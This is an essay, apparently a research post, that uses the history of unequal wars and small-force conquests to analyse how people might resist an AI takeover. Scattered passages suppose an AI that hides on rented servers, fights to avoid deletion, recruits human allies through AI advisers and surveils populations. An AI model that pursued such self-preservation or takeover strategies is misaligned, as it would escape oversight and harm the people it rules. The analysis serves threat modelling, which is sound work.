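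Biddle supports this with statistics on twentieth-century wars, computer simulations and three detailed case studies. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans facing them but failed to break through defences arranged in depth. In the Gulf War of 1991, about 795,000 coalition troops beat a large Iraqi army with only about 240 deaths. In an earlier article, Biddle had simulated one of that war's tank battles and concluded that American losses would have been much higher if the Iraqis had prepared their positions properly, or if the Americans had lacked their advanced equipment. The result therefore depended on both good weapons and Iraqi mistakes, although many people credited the coalition's technology.

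The main difficulty is measuring skill before a battle, which is much harder than saying afterwards that the beaten army fought badly. According to the Dupuy Institute, people who build combat models often leave out how armies use their forces because they think its effects cannot be measured. Biddle himself accepts that predictions based on this factor have a "poor" record.

If Biddle is right, people who had to improvise would fare worst against an AI with better weapons, because they would make the mistakes that give such weapons their full effect. Soldiers need years to learn the modern system, so they would have to learn it before a conflict began. Existing armies have that training, but they learned to hide from people, and a machine with better sensors might find them anyway.

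### Unequal stakes

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000. After 1946 it faced a guerrilla war there, sent nearly 200,000 troops and lost. The United States later sent 500,000 troops and also withdrew. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributes such defeats to a difference in what each side stood to lose. The war was total for the Vietnamese, but it was limited for France and the United States because the Vietnamese could not invade them or threaten their survival.

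A government fighting for survival can ask its citizens for almost anything. In a limited war, it must justify taking money and soldiers from their other priorities, and more of them question the war's purpose the longer it lasts. Even at the height of the Vietnam War, fewer than one American in 400 was serving there. The battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina, but losing it destroyed the French government's political ability to continue. On this view, the weaker side needs to avoid defeat and keep inflicting losses, but it does not need to win battles.

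Mack based his argument on a small number of wars, mostly since 1945, and thought there were too few for statistics. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that strong states often care intensely about places that look unimportant. Britain, for example, fought two tiny Boer republics in South Africa because it believed that the sea route to India, and so its empire, depended on the Cape. He also argues that unequal stakes do not explain why some unequal wars end within weeks while others last for years, or why weak sides have won more often over time.

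An AI's stakes probably would not be limited. If people would delete it after winning, it would have as much to lose as they do. Similarly, Mack expected white settlers in Algeria and Rhodesia to be in many ways more formidable enemies than France or Britain, despite having far fewer resources, because they had nowhere to withdraw to and so almost no reason to hold back. People would have an advantage that the Vietnamese lacked, because they could reach the AI's datacentres, at least early on, and so have a chance of outright victory. But this would also make the war total for the AI, and so remove the restraint that saved so many weaker sides.

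An AI with other aims might fight a limited war. If it wanted a fixed amount of computing power and already had it somewhere safe, it might decide that clearing people out of a mountain range wasn't worth the effort. It could decide this even without voters to object, because the machines it sent there could be doing something more useful. However, people it left alone might build a rival AI, so it might leave them alone only if it had made sure they could not.

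The theory's point about domestic opinion applies less well to an AI. Mack argues that even dictatorships face this pressure, because factions within the elite disagree about what a war is worth, as Portugal's did over its wars in Africa. An AI would have no factions if all its copies shared the same goals, but it might if their goals had drifted apart. An AI that relied on human allies would also have to worry about their morale, and if a government was directing the AI, that government's public would matter too.

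An AI would have no public to tire of a war, but this might hurt humans less than Mack's argument suggests, because the evidence that public opinion decides such wars is mixed. Zhukov, then a researcher at the US National Defense University, studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies were more likely than other states to succeed against insurgents. If impatient voters were the main reason strong states lose, one would expect democracies to do worse. Democracies may succeed more often because they choose their wars more carefully, which an AI could also do.

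### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that strong sides lose when they use the wrong strategy for the enemy they face. He studied 197 wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as unequal if the stronger side still had at least five times as much power as the weaker one. By this measure, the United States and its allies were 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam.

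He sorts strategies by whether they attack the enemy's ability to fight or its will. The stronger side can attack the opposing army directly, or it can use what he calls barbarism, which means systematically breaking the laws of war, for example by killing civilians or bombing cities to no military purpose. The weaker side can defend itself in open battle or fight as guerrillas. He expects these results:

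| | Weaker side fights openly | Weaker side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side attacks the army** | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins |
| **Stronger side uses barbarism** | Weaker side wins | Stronger side wins |

The stronger side can use its power unhindered when both sides' strategies aim at the same thing, but when they aim at different things, the war lasts longer and the stronger side's government comes under the pressure that Mack describes. The results broadly fit this account. Stronger sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which the strategies matched, and weaker sides won 63 per cent of those in which they did not. The mismatched wars lasted 4.86 years on average, against 2.69 for the others, and rose from about 6 per cent of unequal wars in the early nineteenth century to 22 per cent after 1950.

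The 63 per cent figure comes from only 22 mismatched wars in Arreguín-Toft's appendix. The stronger side failed to win 14 of them, counting stalemates and unfinished wars as failures. With so few wars, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. The appendix lists the Vietnam War, his main case study, as a war of matching strategies, although he writes in a footnote that he counted it as mismatched. Moving it would change the 63 per cent very little, but the inconsistency shows how much the classification depends on judgement when one war contains several kinds of fighting.

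Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, add that he groups together conventional wars, urban revolts and guerrilla wars, though success may have different causes in each. His first test also does not control for differences such as terrain or type of government. Nobody can measure a strategy before a war starts, so the theory is more useful for explaining a defeat than for forecasting one.

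One part of this mechanism that looks weak against an AI is its reliance on delay. Delay helps the weaker side because the stronger side loses the will to fight, but an AI's forces might keep growing during the war. If they doubled every year, they would be 29 times as large after 4.86 years, the average length of a mismatched war.

The other is the enemy's restraint, which guerrillas depend on because they have to leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach. After Britain captured the first Boer capital in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. They chose guerrilla war partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British then put civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died, and the Boers lost. In the Caucasus, Russian troops could make no headway against Murid fighters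 in the beech forests of Chechnya, so they cut the forests down and then used heavy artillery on the mountain strongholds.

Arreguín-Toft thinks barbarism often defeats guerrillas but fails if the aim is to govern the survivors. French troops used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957. News of the torture turned opinion in France against the war and strengthened resistance in Algeria, and France gave up the country within a few years. An AI that wanted to govern people, or needed their willing work, might hold back for similar reasons. An AI might also hold back if its training had given it real but incomplete scruples about killing. An AI that only wanted the land, or wanted people out of the way, would not need the survivors' cooperation. The record of guerrilla victories is probably a poor guide to fighting that kind of AI, because the winners were nearly always fighting someone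 who wanted something from the population or had to answer for how it was treated.

### Armies that lose touch with the population

Lyall and Wilson studied only guerrilla wars, 286 of them from 1800 to 2005. Before the First World War, great powers beat insurgents in nearly 81 per cent of cases, and other states did so in 80 per cent. Afterwards the figures fell to 40 and 33 per cent. A win means that the state destroyed the insurgents' organisation or the war ended without political concessions, so compromises do not count as wins.

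Lyall and Wilson blame the change on vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, and in the process learned local languages, rivalries and loyalties. That helped them tell insurgents from everyone else. A mechanised army needs fuel and spare parts that villages can't supply, lives on isolated bases, and has fewer soldiers on foot. The resulting lack of local knowledge, which they call "information starvation", leads it to hurt the wrong people. If staying neutral is no safer than joining the insurgents, more people will join them.

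To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armoured vehicles and sorted the results into four levels. Armies at the lowest level had at least 834 soldiers per vehicle, and those at the highest had no more than 108. After 1917, moving from the lowest level to the highest was associated with a 50 per cent fall in the chance of victory, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 7 to 89 per cent. For the period since 1945, the estimate is a 61 per cent fall, but the figures are rough, and the interval extends past 100 per cent, which is impossible for a fall in probability.

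Lyall and Wilson measured each state's whole army before the war, not the troops it sent. This is an obvious weakness, because a heavily mechanised state might have sent mostly infantry. Niel Smith and Nathan Toronto disputed the finding in 2010. In Lyall and Wilson's data, insurgents also did much better when they had foreign aid and a refuge across the border, and states did worse when they were occupying another country. Rough terrain made no clear difference, which is surprising because people often credit mountains and forests for guerrilla victories.

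A machine army run by an AI could suffer from the same problem if it knew little about the people it was fighting. But the AI might not need to talk to villagers to learn about them. If it could read phone messages and follow people through cameras, it would know more about a town than any nineteenth-century garrison did. People could deprive it of some of this information by giving up their phones and meeting in person, but they would then find it harder to organise. An AI that didn't care whom it killed would not need to tell insurgents from bystanders. It would then depend on local people only while it needed them to repair its machines and keep the power on.

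Early in a conflict, the roles might be reversed. A system hiding on rented servers would be the guerrilla, with few resources of its own and a need to avoid open battle, and governments would be the mechanised army. Their investigators would have to distinguish its programs from those of millions of ordinary customers, or else shut down whole datacentres, disrupting hospitals and businesses. Many voters might not yet believe that the danger was serious. Until they did, the limited stakes and divided public that Mack describes would be problems for the human side.

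## Conquests in which late resistance failed

A side that starts with very few people can come to rule a much larger one. In 1519 the Spaniard Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and two years later he controlled the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. From 1507 Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that these conquests make an AI takeover more plausible.

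Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors show that a single AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined. He was answering people who thought it would need that much power, and by his account the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano had both made versions of this argument. On their view, a new AI would begin with the resources of one laboratory, so it would need either godlike technology or a long period of growing much faster than everyone else. The conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources, only modestly better technology, and little knowledge of the places they invaded. They also fought each other. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fell into civil war before it had finished conquering Peru.

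Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that the Spaniards' other advantage was cunning gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. But the warriors would also have lacked a distant king to speak for, and Kokotajlo accepts that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed their claim to represent a great power to get a hearing at all.

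Kokotajlo based the essay on encyclopedia articles and later read several long histories that he thought confirmed it. The histories also show when people began to resist, and that timing matters more for the claim about late countermoves.

### Mexico

Cortés reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in November 1519. The city stood on an island in a lake, connected to the shore by causeways, and had 200,000 to 300,000 inhabitants. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him in. About a week later, Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and began giving orders through him. A history textbook from Macmillan calls Moctezuma's hesitation disastrous.

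The city did not revolt for another six months. In May 1520 Cortés left for the coast to fight the Spaniards who had come to arrest him, and his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, mistook a religious festival for the start of a revolt. According to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, Alvarado's men killed thousands of people, which caused the revolt he had feared. Cortés beat the new arrivals, recruited the survivors and marched back into the city, where the Aztecs besieged him. Moctezuma died during the fighting, killed either by a rock someone threw at him while he was trying to calm the crowd (EBSCO) or by the Spaniards (Kokotajlo).

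On the night of 30 June the Spaniards tried to slip away along a causeway. The Aztecs had removed its bridges, and attacked from canoes on both sides. Estimates of the dead vary widely, but most historians think several hundred Spaniards and a few thousand of their native allies died. Cortés lost all his cannon and most of his horses. This was fully a late countermove, because the Aztecs had already let their enemy in and lost their ruler, yet they organised it within weeks and drove the Spaniards out. A large Aztec force caught up with the survivors a week later at Otumba, but a few horsemen charged and killed its commander, and the army broke up.

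The weakened Spaniards then retreated to Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed them. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance, and a young general, Xicotencatl, wanted to accept, but the other leaders overruled him. They had fought Cortés the year before but evidently feared the Aztecs more. Cortés also promised them a share of the plunder.

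The Aztecs also failed to get help from the west. *The Aztec empire's collapse shows why ruling through coercion and force fails*, an article from January 2026, describes a mission they sent in 1520 to the Tarascan kingdom, which they had been fighting since 1476. The envoys' warning about the Spaniards was accurate, but the Tarascans sent no army. They thought the Aztecs deceitful and dangerous, and their king had just died, probably of smallpox.

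Smallpox had arrived with the second Spanish expedition. It reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, lasted about two months, and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, who had led the uprising. It also killed Tlaxcalans, including one of Cortés's main supporters. Most Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children. Even the deaths among his allies increased Cortés's influence, because several towns asked him to choose successors to their dead lords.

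Cortés spent the winter preparing. A shipbuilder in his party made the parts for 13 small warships in Tlaxcala, and porters carried them over the mountains to the lake. When the siege began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by various estimates, 70,000 to 200,000 native soldiers. The ships cut off the city's food, and his men broke the aqueduct that brought its drinking water.

The Aztecs were learning quickly by then. They drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the ships, and tied captured swords to long poles for use against horses. On 30 June they lured an attacking force into a gap in a causeway, took more than 50 Spaniards alive and sacrificed them. Aztec priests announced that the remaining Spaniards would be dead in eight days, and most of Cortés's allies went home to wait and see whether the prophecy came true. When it failed, they began to come back. The city surrendered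 on 13 August.

### Peru

The Inca empire was bigger, with perhaps 10 million people. Lakeman (2025) notes in *Conquest of the Incas* that the Spaniards rarely had more than 500 men in one place there. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had spread overland ahead of them and killed the emperor and his heir in the 1520s. Two of the emperor's other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived.

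The Inca emperor Atahualpa had scouts follow the Spaniards up from the coast. He could have blocked them in the mountain passes, but he let them reach the town of Cajamarca and went to meet them on 16 November 1532 with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro had hidden his men in buildings around the square. They fired their few guns, charged on horseback, killed at least 2,000 people in a couple of hours and captured Atahualpa. No Spaniard died. An army of tens of thousands was camped nearby but did nothing, because an attack might have got Atahualpa killed and he was ordering his subjects to collect a ransom in gold. The Spaniards held him for eight months, took the gold and executed him.

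After that the Incas resisted one faction at a time. Atahualpa's generals fought on in 1533 and 1534, but the people of Cusco, the capital, had been on the losing side of the civil war and welcomed Pizarro as a liberator. Pizarro crowned another of Atahualpa's brothers, Manco, as a puppet emperor, and Manco helped him fight the generals. The Incas therefore had the disadvantage that Lanchester's square law describes for ten groups that meet their attackers separately.

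Manco changed sides after the Spaniards had chained him, robbed him and insulted his family. He escaped in April 1536, after Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, had taken several hundred men to Chile. Manco then besieged Cusco with an army that most estimates put at 100,000 or more. Fewer than 200 Spaniards defended the city, with about 80 horses and some native allies. The Incas set the thatched roofs on fire with heated stones and seized Sacsayhuaman, the fortress above the city. The Spaniards recaptured it after several days of fighting.

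In the mountains, Manco's general Quizo caught four columns of reinforcements in narrow valleys, rolled boulders onto them and killed almost everyone, close to 200 Spaniards. Quizo then attacked Lima, which lies on flat ground near the coast. Spanish cavalry charged his army in the open and killed him and many of his officers.

The Incas gained horses, swords and guns from these victories, and took prisoners whom they put to work making gunpowder. When the Spaniards tried to capture Manco at Ollantaytambo in January 1537, his men fired captured guns and diverted a river to flood the plain, where the Spanish horses floundered. Witnesses saw Manco himself riding a captured horse and carrying a lance, only four years after Cajamarca. But he had too few horses and too little powder, and his soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant their fields. In the spring Almagro returned from Chile,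 and the siege ended.

Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of steep forest northwest of Cusco. Spanish fugitives he had sheltered murdered him there in the mid-1540s. His sons kept the small state going until 1572, when a Spanish army captured the last of them, Túpac Amaru, and beheaded him. The World History Encyclopedia counts this as a 36-year guerrilla war. Manco did not win, but he limited the damage for the people of Vilcabamba, who governed themselves for a generation longer than the rest of the empire. Fighting among the Spaniards during much of that time helped him.

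### Ports in the Indian Ocean

Albuquerque wanted to control the ports through which spices travelled to Europe, and had no plan to conquer the states behind them. He took Goa, on India's west coast, in early 1510 with hardly a fight. In May the army of Bijapur, the inland state that owned the city, arrived and drove him out. The monsoon trapped his ships in the river for weeks, short of food and under fire, but Bijapur had no fleet that could destroy them. In November, while Bijapur's main army was busy elsewhere, he returned with more ships and stormed the city with help from Timoji, a local corsair who had originally urged him to attack. Bijapur's late response in May had retaken the city, but the attackers survived and could choose when to return.

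The sultan of Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, had two years' warning. His men had attacked a Portuguese expedition in 1509 and taken prisoners, and Albuquerque arrived in July 1511 to demand their release. The sultan had plenty of artillery and far more soldiers than the roughly 1,100 in the Portuguese fleet. But Malacca was a city of foreign merchants, some of whom disliked him, and Chinese traders lent Albuquerque boats. After the second assault the sultan withdrew inland, apparently expecting the Portuguese to loot the city and leave like other raiders, but they stayed and built a stone fortress. He and his heirs attacked it repeatedly for years and never retook the city.

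Albuquerque had not completed his plan by 1513, although Kokotajlo writes that he had. In March of that year he attacked Aden, the port that guards the entrance to the Red Sea. He had no allies inside, the walls were high, and his scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men. He gave up within a day, so spices kept reaching Europe through Egypt. He did gain full control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515, shortly before he died.

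Aden had prepared its walls in advance, and they held against Afonso de Albuquerque, who had already taken Goa and Malacca. The city was also lucky, since he might have captured it with better ladders.

### Omdurman

The gap in weapons was much wider in Sudan in 1898. An Islamic movement led by a man known as the Mahdi had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 in 1883 and captured Khartoum in 1885. His successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi, ruled from Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. In 1896 an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener began to advance up the river, building a railway across the desert as it went. It brought magazine rifles, artillery, gunboats and Maxim guns, an early type of machine gun.

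The Khalifa waited for Kitchener's army to come to him. On 2 September 1898, about 52,000 of his men attacked Kitchener's force of some 26,000 across open ground in daylight. Around 10,800 of the Khalifa's men died and perhaps 16,000 were wounded. Kitchener lost 48 dead and about 380 wounded.

Each of Kitchener's soldiers killed, on average, about 450 times as many enemies as each of the Khalifa's did. Under the square law, the Khalifa would have needed about 21 times Kitchener's numbers for an even fight, or well over half a million men. This figure is rough, since most of his soldiers never got within range to use their weapons, but a few thousand more men would have helped him little. His side had captured thousands of rifles in the 1880s but could not make good ammunition for them.

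Some of the Khalifa's commanders had suggested attacking in the dark, when Kitchener's guns would have been far less accurate. The Khalifa refused, reportedly because he feared his army would fall into confusion. A night attack might have killed many more British soldiers, and he could have ordered one until the last few hours before the battle.

### Disease, allies and chosen examples

Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. They cited historians and Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* for the view that Old World diseases destroyed the American empires and the conquistadors took over what was left. On this view, the lesson for AI is about engineered pandemics and has little to do with cunning.

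Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and then lost the city before smallpox reached it. He also argued that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent, a force that beat an empire 10,000 times its size would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size.

One critic answered that a country that loses 90 per cent of its people loses more than 90 per cent of its strength, because its chain of command collapses, its fields go untended, and the survivors are sick or nursing others. That seems right for a loss that large, but both empires had probably lost well under 90 per cent when the decisive fighting took place, and the worst losses came over the following decades. Kokotajlo added that the Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans, yet small bands of foreigners did not take over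 their kingdoms. For a while he limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading more history.

He was probably right about the timing, but he was too quick to drop the limit. Cortés first entered Tenochtitlan without the help of smallpox, but the disease killed the leader of the resistance halfway between the expulsion of the Spanish and their siege of the city. In Peru, smallpox helped start the civil war that gave Pizarro his allies. It also made the conquests last, because it left far fewer people in later generations who could rebel.

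The second objection is that the Spaniards did not really conquer Mexico with a small force. If about 99% of the besiegers were local people, the war looks more like a rebellion by the Aztecs' enemies, in which they and the Spaniards used each other. Many recent historians prefer this account. Kokotajlo accepts the facts and thinks they support his argument. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the attacker persuades people to obey. The attacker starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. It also helps if the attacker is the obvious one to rally around, because each faction then offers its support in the expectation that the others will too.

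An AI could find human allies in the same way. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, rather than between people and robots. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders and obedient humans are putting down revolts by the rest. This is a better historical analogy than any comparison of weapons, because it doesn't require the AI to have factories and it fits what happened in Tlaxcala. A government that was losing to its neighbour might accept a rogue AI's help for reasons as sensible as the Tlaxcalans' were. The alliance did not turn out especially badly for the Tlaxcalans, who kept special privileges under Spanish rule, though the Spaniards broke many of their promises to their allies. However, Cortés offered the Tlaxcalans victory over an enemy who was already threatening them. An AI would find it harder to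 recruit anyone who believed it meant to dispose of all humans afterwards.

Kokotajlo also had to explain why he chose these three men. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar conquests around the same time, and found Albuquerque by looking for one. This is better than picking three favourites, but he was still looking for a success. When someone at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world.

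Some expeditions also failed in battle. In 1517 Maya warriors killed about half of the first Spanish expedition to fight its way ashore on the coast of Yucatán. In early 1510 defenders at Calicut, in India, killed the commander of a Portuguese assault and wounded Albuquerque. A few weeks later, herders near the Cape of Good Hope killed Francisco de Almeida, whom Albuquerque had just replaced, and about 60 others. A fair count would include these failures. The conquests of Mexico and Peru would probably still look remarkable, but a small expedition's chance of success would look much lower than three out of three.

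### Whether the Europeans were stronger at all

The political scientist J. C. Sharman has a more basic objection to explaining early European expansion by superior power. Historians often attribute the expansion to a "military revolution", in which constant war at home gave Europeans better guns, drilled infantry and stronger states. *Myths of military revolution* points out that the overseas expeditions had almost none of these advantages. They were tiny and seldom used the massed musketeers who dominated battles in Europe. Sharman thinks Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution mainly by winning local support and deferring to powerful rulers who could have expelled them.

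Sharman develops the argument in his book *Empires of the Weak* (2019). According to StrategyPage's summary, the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building huge land empires in the same centuries, while Europeans did so only in the Americas, where disease counted for more than military skill. Europeans did come to dominate the Indian Ocean, but Sharman's explanation, according to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, is that Asian rulers mostly cared about land and did not much mind who controlled the sea. The ports Albuquerque took are therefore weak evidence about conquest. Bijapur, for example, remained a considerable power for more than 170 years after losing Goa.

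Sharman is persuasive about Asia and less so about the Americas. Local allies and disease do not explain how 168 men could kill thousands at Cajamarca without losing anyone. Surprise explains much of this, since most of the victims were unarmed, but horses and steel also helped, and they remained an advantage in open country for years. He may also underrate ships. Bijapur could not defeat Albuquerque for good in 1510 because it could not follow him out to sea.

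If Sharman is right, there was no large capability gap between the two sides in the early conquests. Kokotajlo wrote that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion became even stronger, because a small force could then win without one. That supports the claim that small forces can win, but it removes much of the reason to expect an AI to be the small force that does. If the Spaniards won through luck, disease and rivalries among local peoples, we can infer little from their success about what greater intelligence would achieve. Omdurman is the only one of these cases in which a wide gap settled the outcome almost by itself, and that gap was in weapons, which Kitchener's side had decades to develop and ample time to bring up the Nile.

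### What another year would have changed

The Aztecs would probably have won if they had fought at the causeways in November 1519. In June 1520 they drove out a considerably larger Spanish force there, even though their emperor was dead and some of their leading nobles had already been killed. Atahualpa had an even easier opportunity in 1532, when Pizarro's men were leading their horses up mountain paths like those where the Inca general Quizo later destroyed whole Spanish columns. Both rulers knew where the Spaniards were and how many had come. They misjudged what so few men would dare to do, and the Incas had apparently never heard what had happened in Mexico.

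Starting sooner would not have helped everyone. Manco timed his rebellion well, because in early 1535 Almagro's men would still have been in Peru to fight him. He would have needed to join Atahualpa's generals in 1533 instead of helping to defeat them, but he had no reason to want that until he had lived under the Spaniards for a while. The sultan of Malacca already had two years' notice, but he used it less well than he could have because he misunderstood what his enemy wanted.

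The Khalifa would almost certainly have lost a battle in the open in 1897 as well. He might have done better by attacking the railway while Kitchener was still building it, since his army depended on it for food and ammunition. That would have delayed the invasion, but Britain could have paid for another one.

The same problem applies to the victories that the Aztecs and Incas might have won. Four Spanish expeditions reached the coast of Mexico between 1517 and 1520, and if the Aztecs had killed every man in the third, the fourth would still have brought smallpox. An early victory would have given them time, and Manco's captured horse suggests that they could have done quite a lot with it. But they would have had to use that time to learn about the Spaniards and make peace with Tlaxcala, and after an easy victory they might not have seen the need.

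## Societies that caught up or held out

Pedro de Valdivia, who had served under Pizarro in Peru, led the next Spanish conquest south into Chile. In 1550 he crossed the Biobío River into the country of the Mapuche, who had no horses, iron or guns. Within about fifty years they had driven the Spaniards back across the river, and they stayed independent until the 1880s. A few other societies also began to respond only after they could see how far behind they were, and still caught up or stayed independent for a long time.

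### The Mapuche

The Spaniards captured a Mapuche boy named Lautaro, and Valdivia made him a servant and then a groom. Lautaro learned how the soldiers rode and fought, then escaped. In December 1553 he attacked Valdivia at Tucapel with one group of warriors after another, each arriving fresh while the Spaniards' horses grew tired. Valdivia and all of his fifty or so Spaniards died. Lanchester's square law, which ignores fatigue, predicts that splitting his force would have weakened Lautaro. His tactics were a late countermove in the strict sense, because he worked them out in response to the invasion.

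The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557, and epidemics killed a large part of his people, but the war went on. The Mapuche had no emperor or capital whose capture could end it. They lived in small communities that often fought each other but could act together against an outside enemy. To call their leaders together, they sent round an arrow stained with llama's blood, with knotted red threads that showed where and when to meet. The assembled leaders then elected a commander.

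They also adopted the horse, which was among Spain's greatest advantages in open country. By the end of the century they were fighting on horseback, and in December 1598 they surprised and killed the governor of Chile at Curalaba. Over the next six years or so, the Spaniards lost seven towns south of the Biobío, and in 1641 they accepted the river as a border. The Inca rebel Manco had captured guns but ran short of powder, whereas horses needed none and a herd could replace its losses by breeding.

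Spain could probably have conquered the Mapuche with a large enough army, but it never thought their land worth the expense. Chile, which became independent in 1818, wanted the land for farms. In 1861 its army began advancing from one line of forts to the next, with railways, telegraph lines and repeating rifles. The Mapuche still had horses but could not make rifles or railways. More than 700 Mapuche died in a failed uprising in November 1881, and Chile finished the occupation in 1883.

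### Japan

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed four warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun, who governed in the emperor's name, had no ships that could stop him. Perry came back the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogun's officials signed a treaty. By 1858 five Western powers had treaties that opened more ports and limited Japan's right to tax imports. The treaties also gave foreigners extraterritoriality, so a foreigner accused of a crime in Japan was tried in his own consul's court.

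More than ten years before Perry reached Japan, Dutch traders told the shogun's officials about Britain's victory over China. In 1852 the traders warned them that Perry was coming. The officials did little in response to either report.

Japan's first attempts to resist by force failed. The country was divided into more than 250 largely self-governing domains, and in 1863 one of them, Chōshū, fired on foreign ships. A fleet from four countries destroyed its guns the next year. The British also shelled the main town of another domain, Satsuma. Both domains survived these defeats because the winners sailed away. The two domains bought Western weapons, sent students to Britain, and overthrew the shogun in 1868.

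The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. It sent many of its leaders abroad for more than a year to study foreign institutions and hired several thousand foreign engineers, officers and teachers. It also rewrote Japan's laws along European lines, which removed the foreigners' main argument for keeping their own courts. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its courts in Japan, and did so on 17 July 1899, 46 years after Perry arrived.

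In 1904 Japan went to war with Russia. At the battle of Tsushima in May 1905, its navy destroyed or captured most of a Russian fleet that had sailed halfway round the world. About 5,000 Russians and 117 Japanese died. Japan was still the weaker country overall. It was running out of money and trained men when Russia, which faced a revolution at home, agreed to make peace. British shipyards had built Japan's battleships, and lenders in London and New York had paid for much of the war. Britain had been Japan's ally since 1902, which discouraged France from helping Russia.

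Japan had time to do all this partly because the strong powers were busy elsewhere. Russia, Britain and France fought in the Crimea until 1856, Britain then fought a rebellion in India and a war in China, and the Americans had their civil war. The powers also blocked each other. In 1861 Russian sailors began building a base on the island of Tsushima, but left after British warships arrived. None of the powers was set on governing Japan, so in its early defeats Japan lost control of ports and tariffs, which it could later win back. The shogun's government did not survive. People who had to change this much to keep up with an AI might also lose institutions they hoped to protect.

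### Qing China

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, had earlier and harsher warnings than Japan. Britain defeated it in the First Opium War in 1842. Britain and France defeated it again in 1860 and burned the emperor's summer palace. Soon after the first defeat, the scholar Wei Yuan published a long study of Western countries and their weapons. Few Chinese officials took notice of it, though Japanese reformers read it keenly in the 1850s.

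From 1861 a group of Chinese officials began to modernise, in what historians call the Self-Strengthening Movement. They built arsenals and shipyards, and bought two battleships from Germany that were larger than anything in Japan's navy. When China and Japan went to war over Korea in 1894, China's northern fleet lost five ships in the main sea battle and Japan lost none. China made peace the following April and gave up Taiwan. The two countries had almost the same amount of time to modernise. China lost to Japan 53 years after its defeat by Britain, and Japan defeated Russia 52 years after Perry's arrival.

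Much of the difference came from how each country organised its response. Japan's government abolished the domains and built one army and one navy. In China, powerful provincial officials controlled separate fleets. When French ships destroyed the fleet at Fuzhou in 1884, the northern fleet stayed away, and ten years later the southern fleets mostly left the northern fleet to fight Japan alone. Conservative officials in Beijing also attacked reformers for copying foreigners.

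The northern fleet, which had been the strongest in East Asia, also bought no major warships after 1888. Over the next six years Japan bought faster ships with guns that fired several times as quickly, and the northern fleet fell behind.

However, China's task was harder. The Taiping Rebellion killed perhaps 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, while the government was also fighting Britain and France. China was also a richer target than Japan, with more borders to defend. Calling its reforms a failure relies partly on hindsight, since many foreign observers in 1894 expected China to defeat Japan. China lost territory and money but was never fully conquered, so its response may have achieved something by the lower standard of limiting the damage.

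Even so, fifty years of warning were not enough, because the government could not agree on how to use them. The same could happen with AI if governments had years to respond but each agency or country built its own defences and expected the others to manage without help.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia first fought Italy in 1887, after Italian troops had occupied part of the Red Sea coast. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italian diplomats when he dealt with other countries, but the Italian text required him to, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate.

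Menelik rejected Italy's reading of their treaty and kept buying weapons. Italy had supplied him with rifles when it hoped he would be a useful ally. France and Russia helped him get more because neither wanted Italy or its friend Britain to become stronger in the region. By 1896 most of his soldiers had modern rifles, and he had some artillery. He had bought the weapons and won over the regional lords before Italy's main invasion, so his victory is mostly evidence for the value of preparing options in advance.

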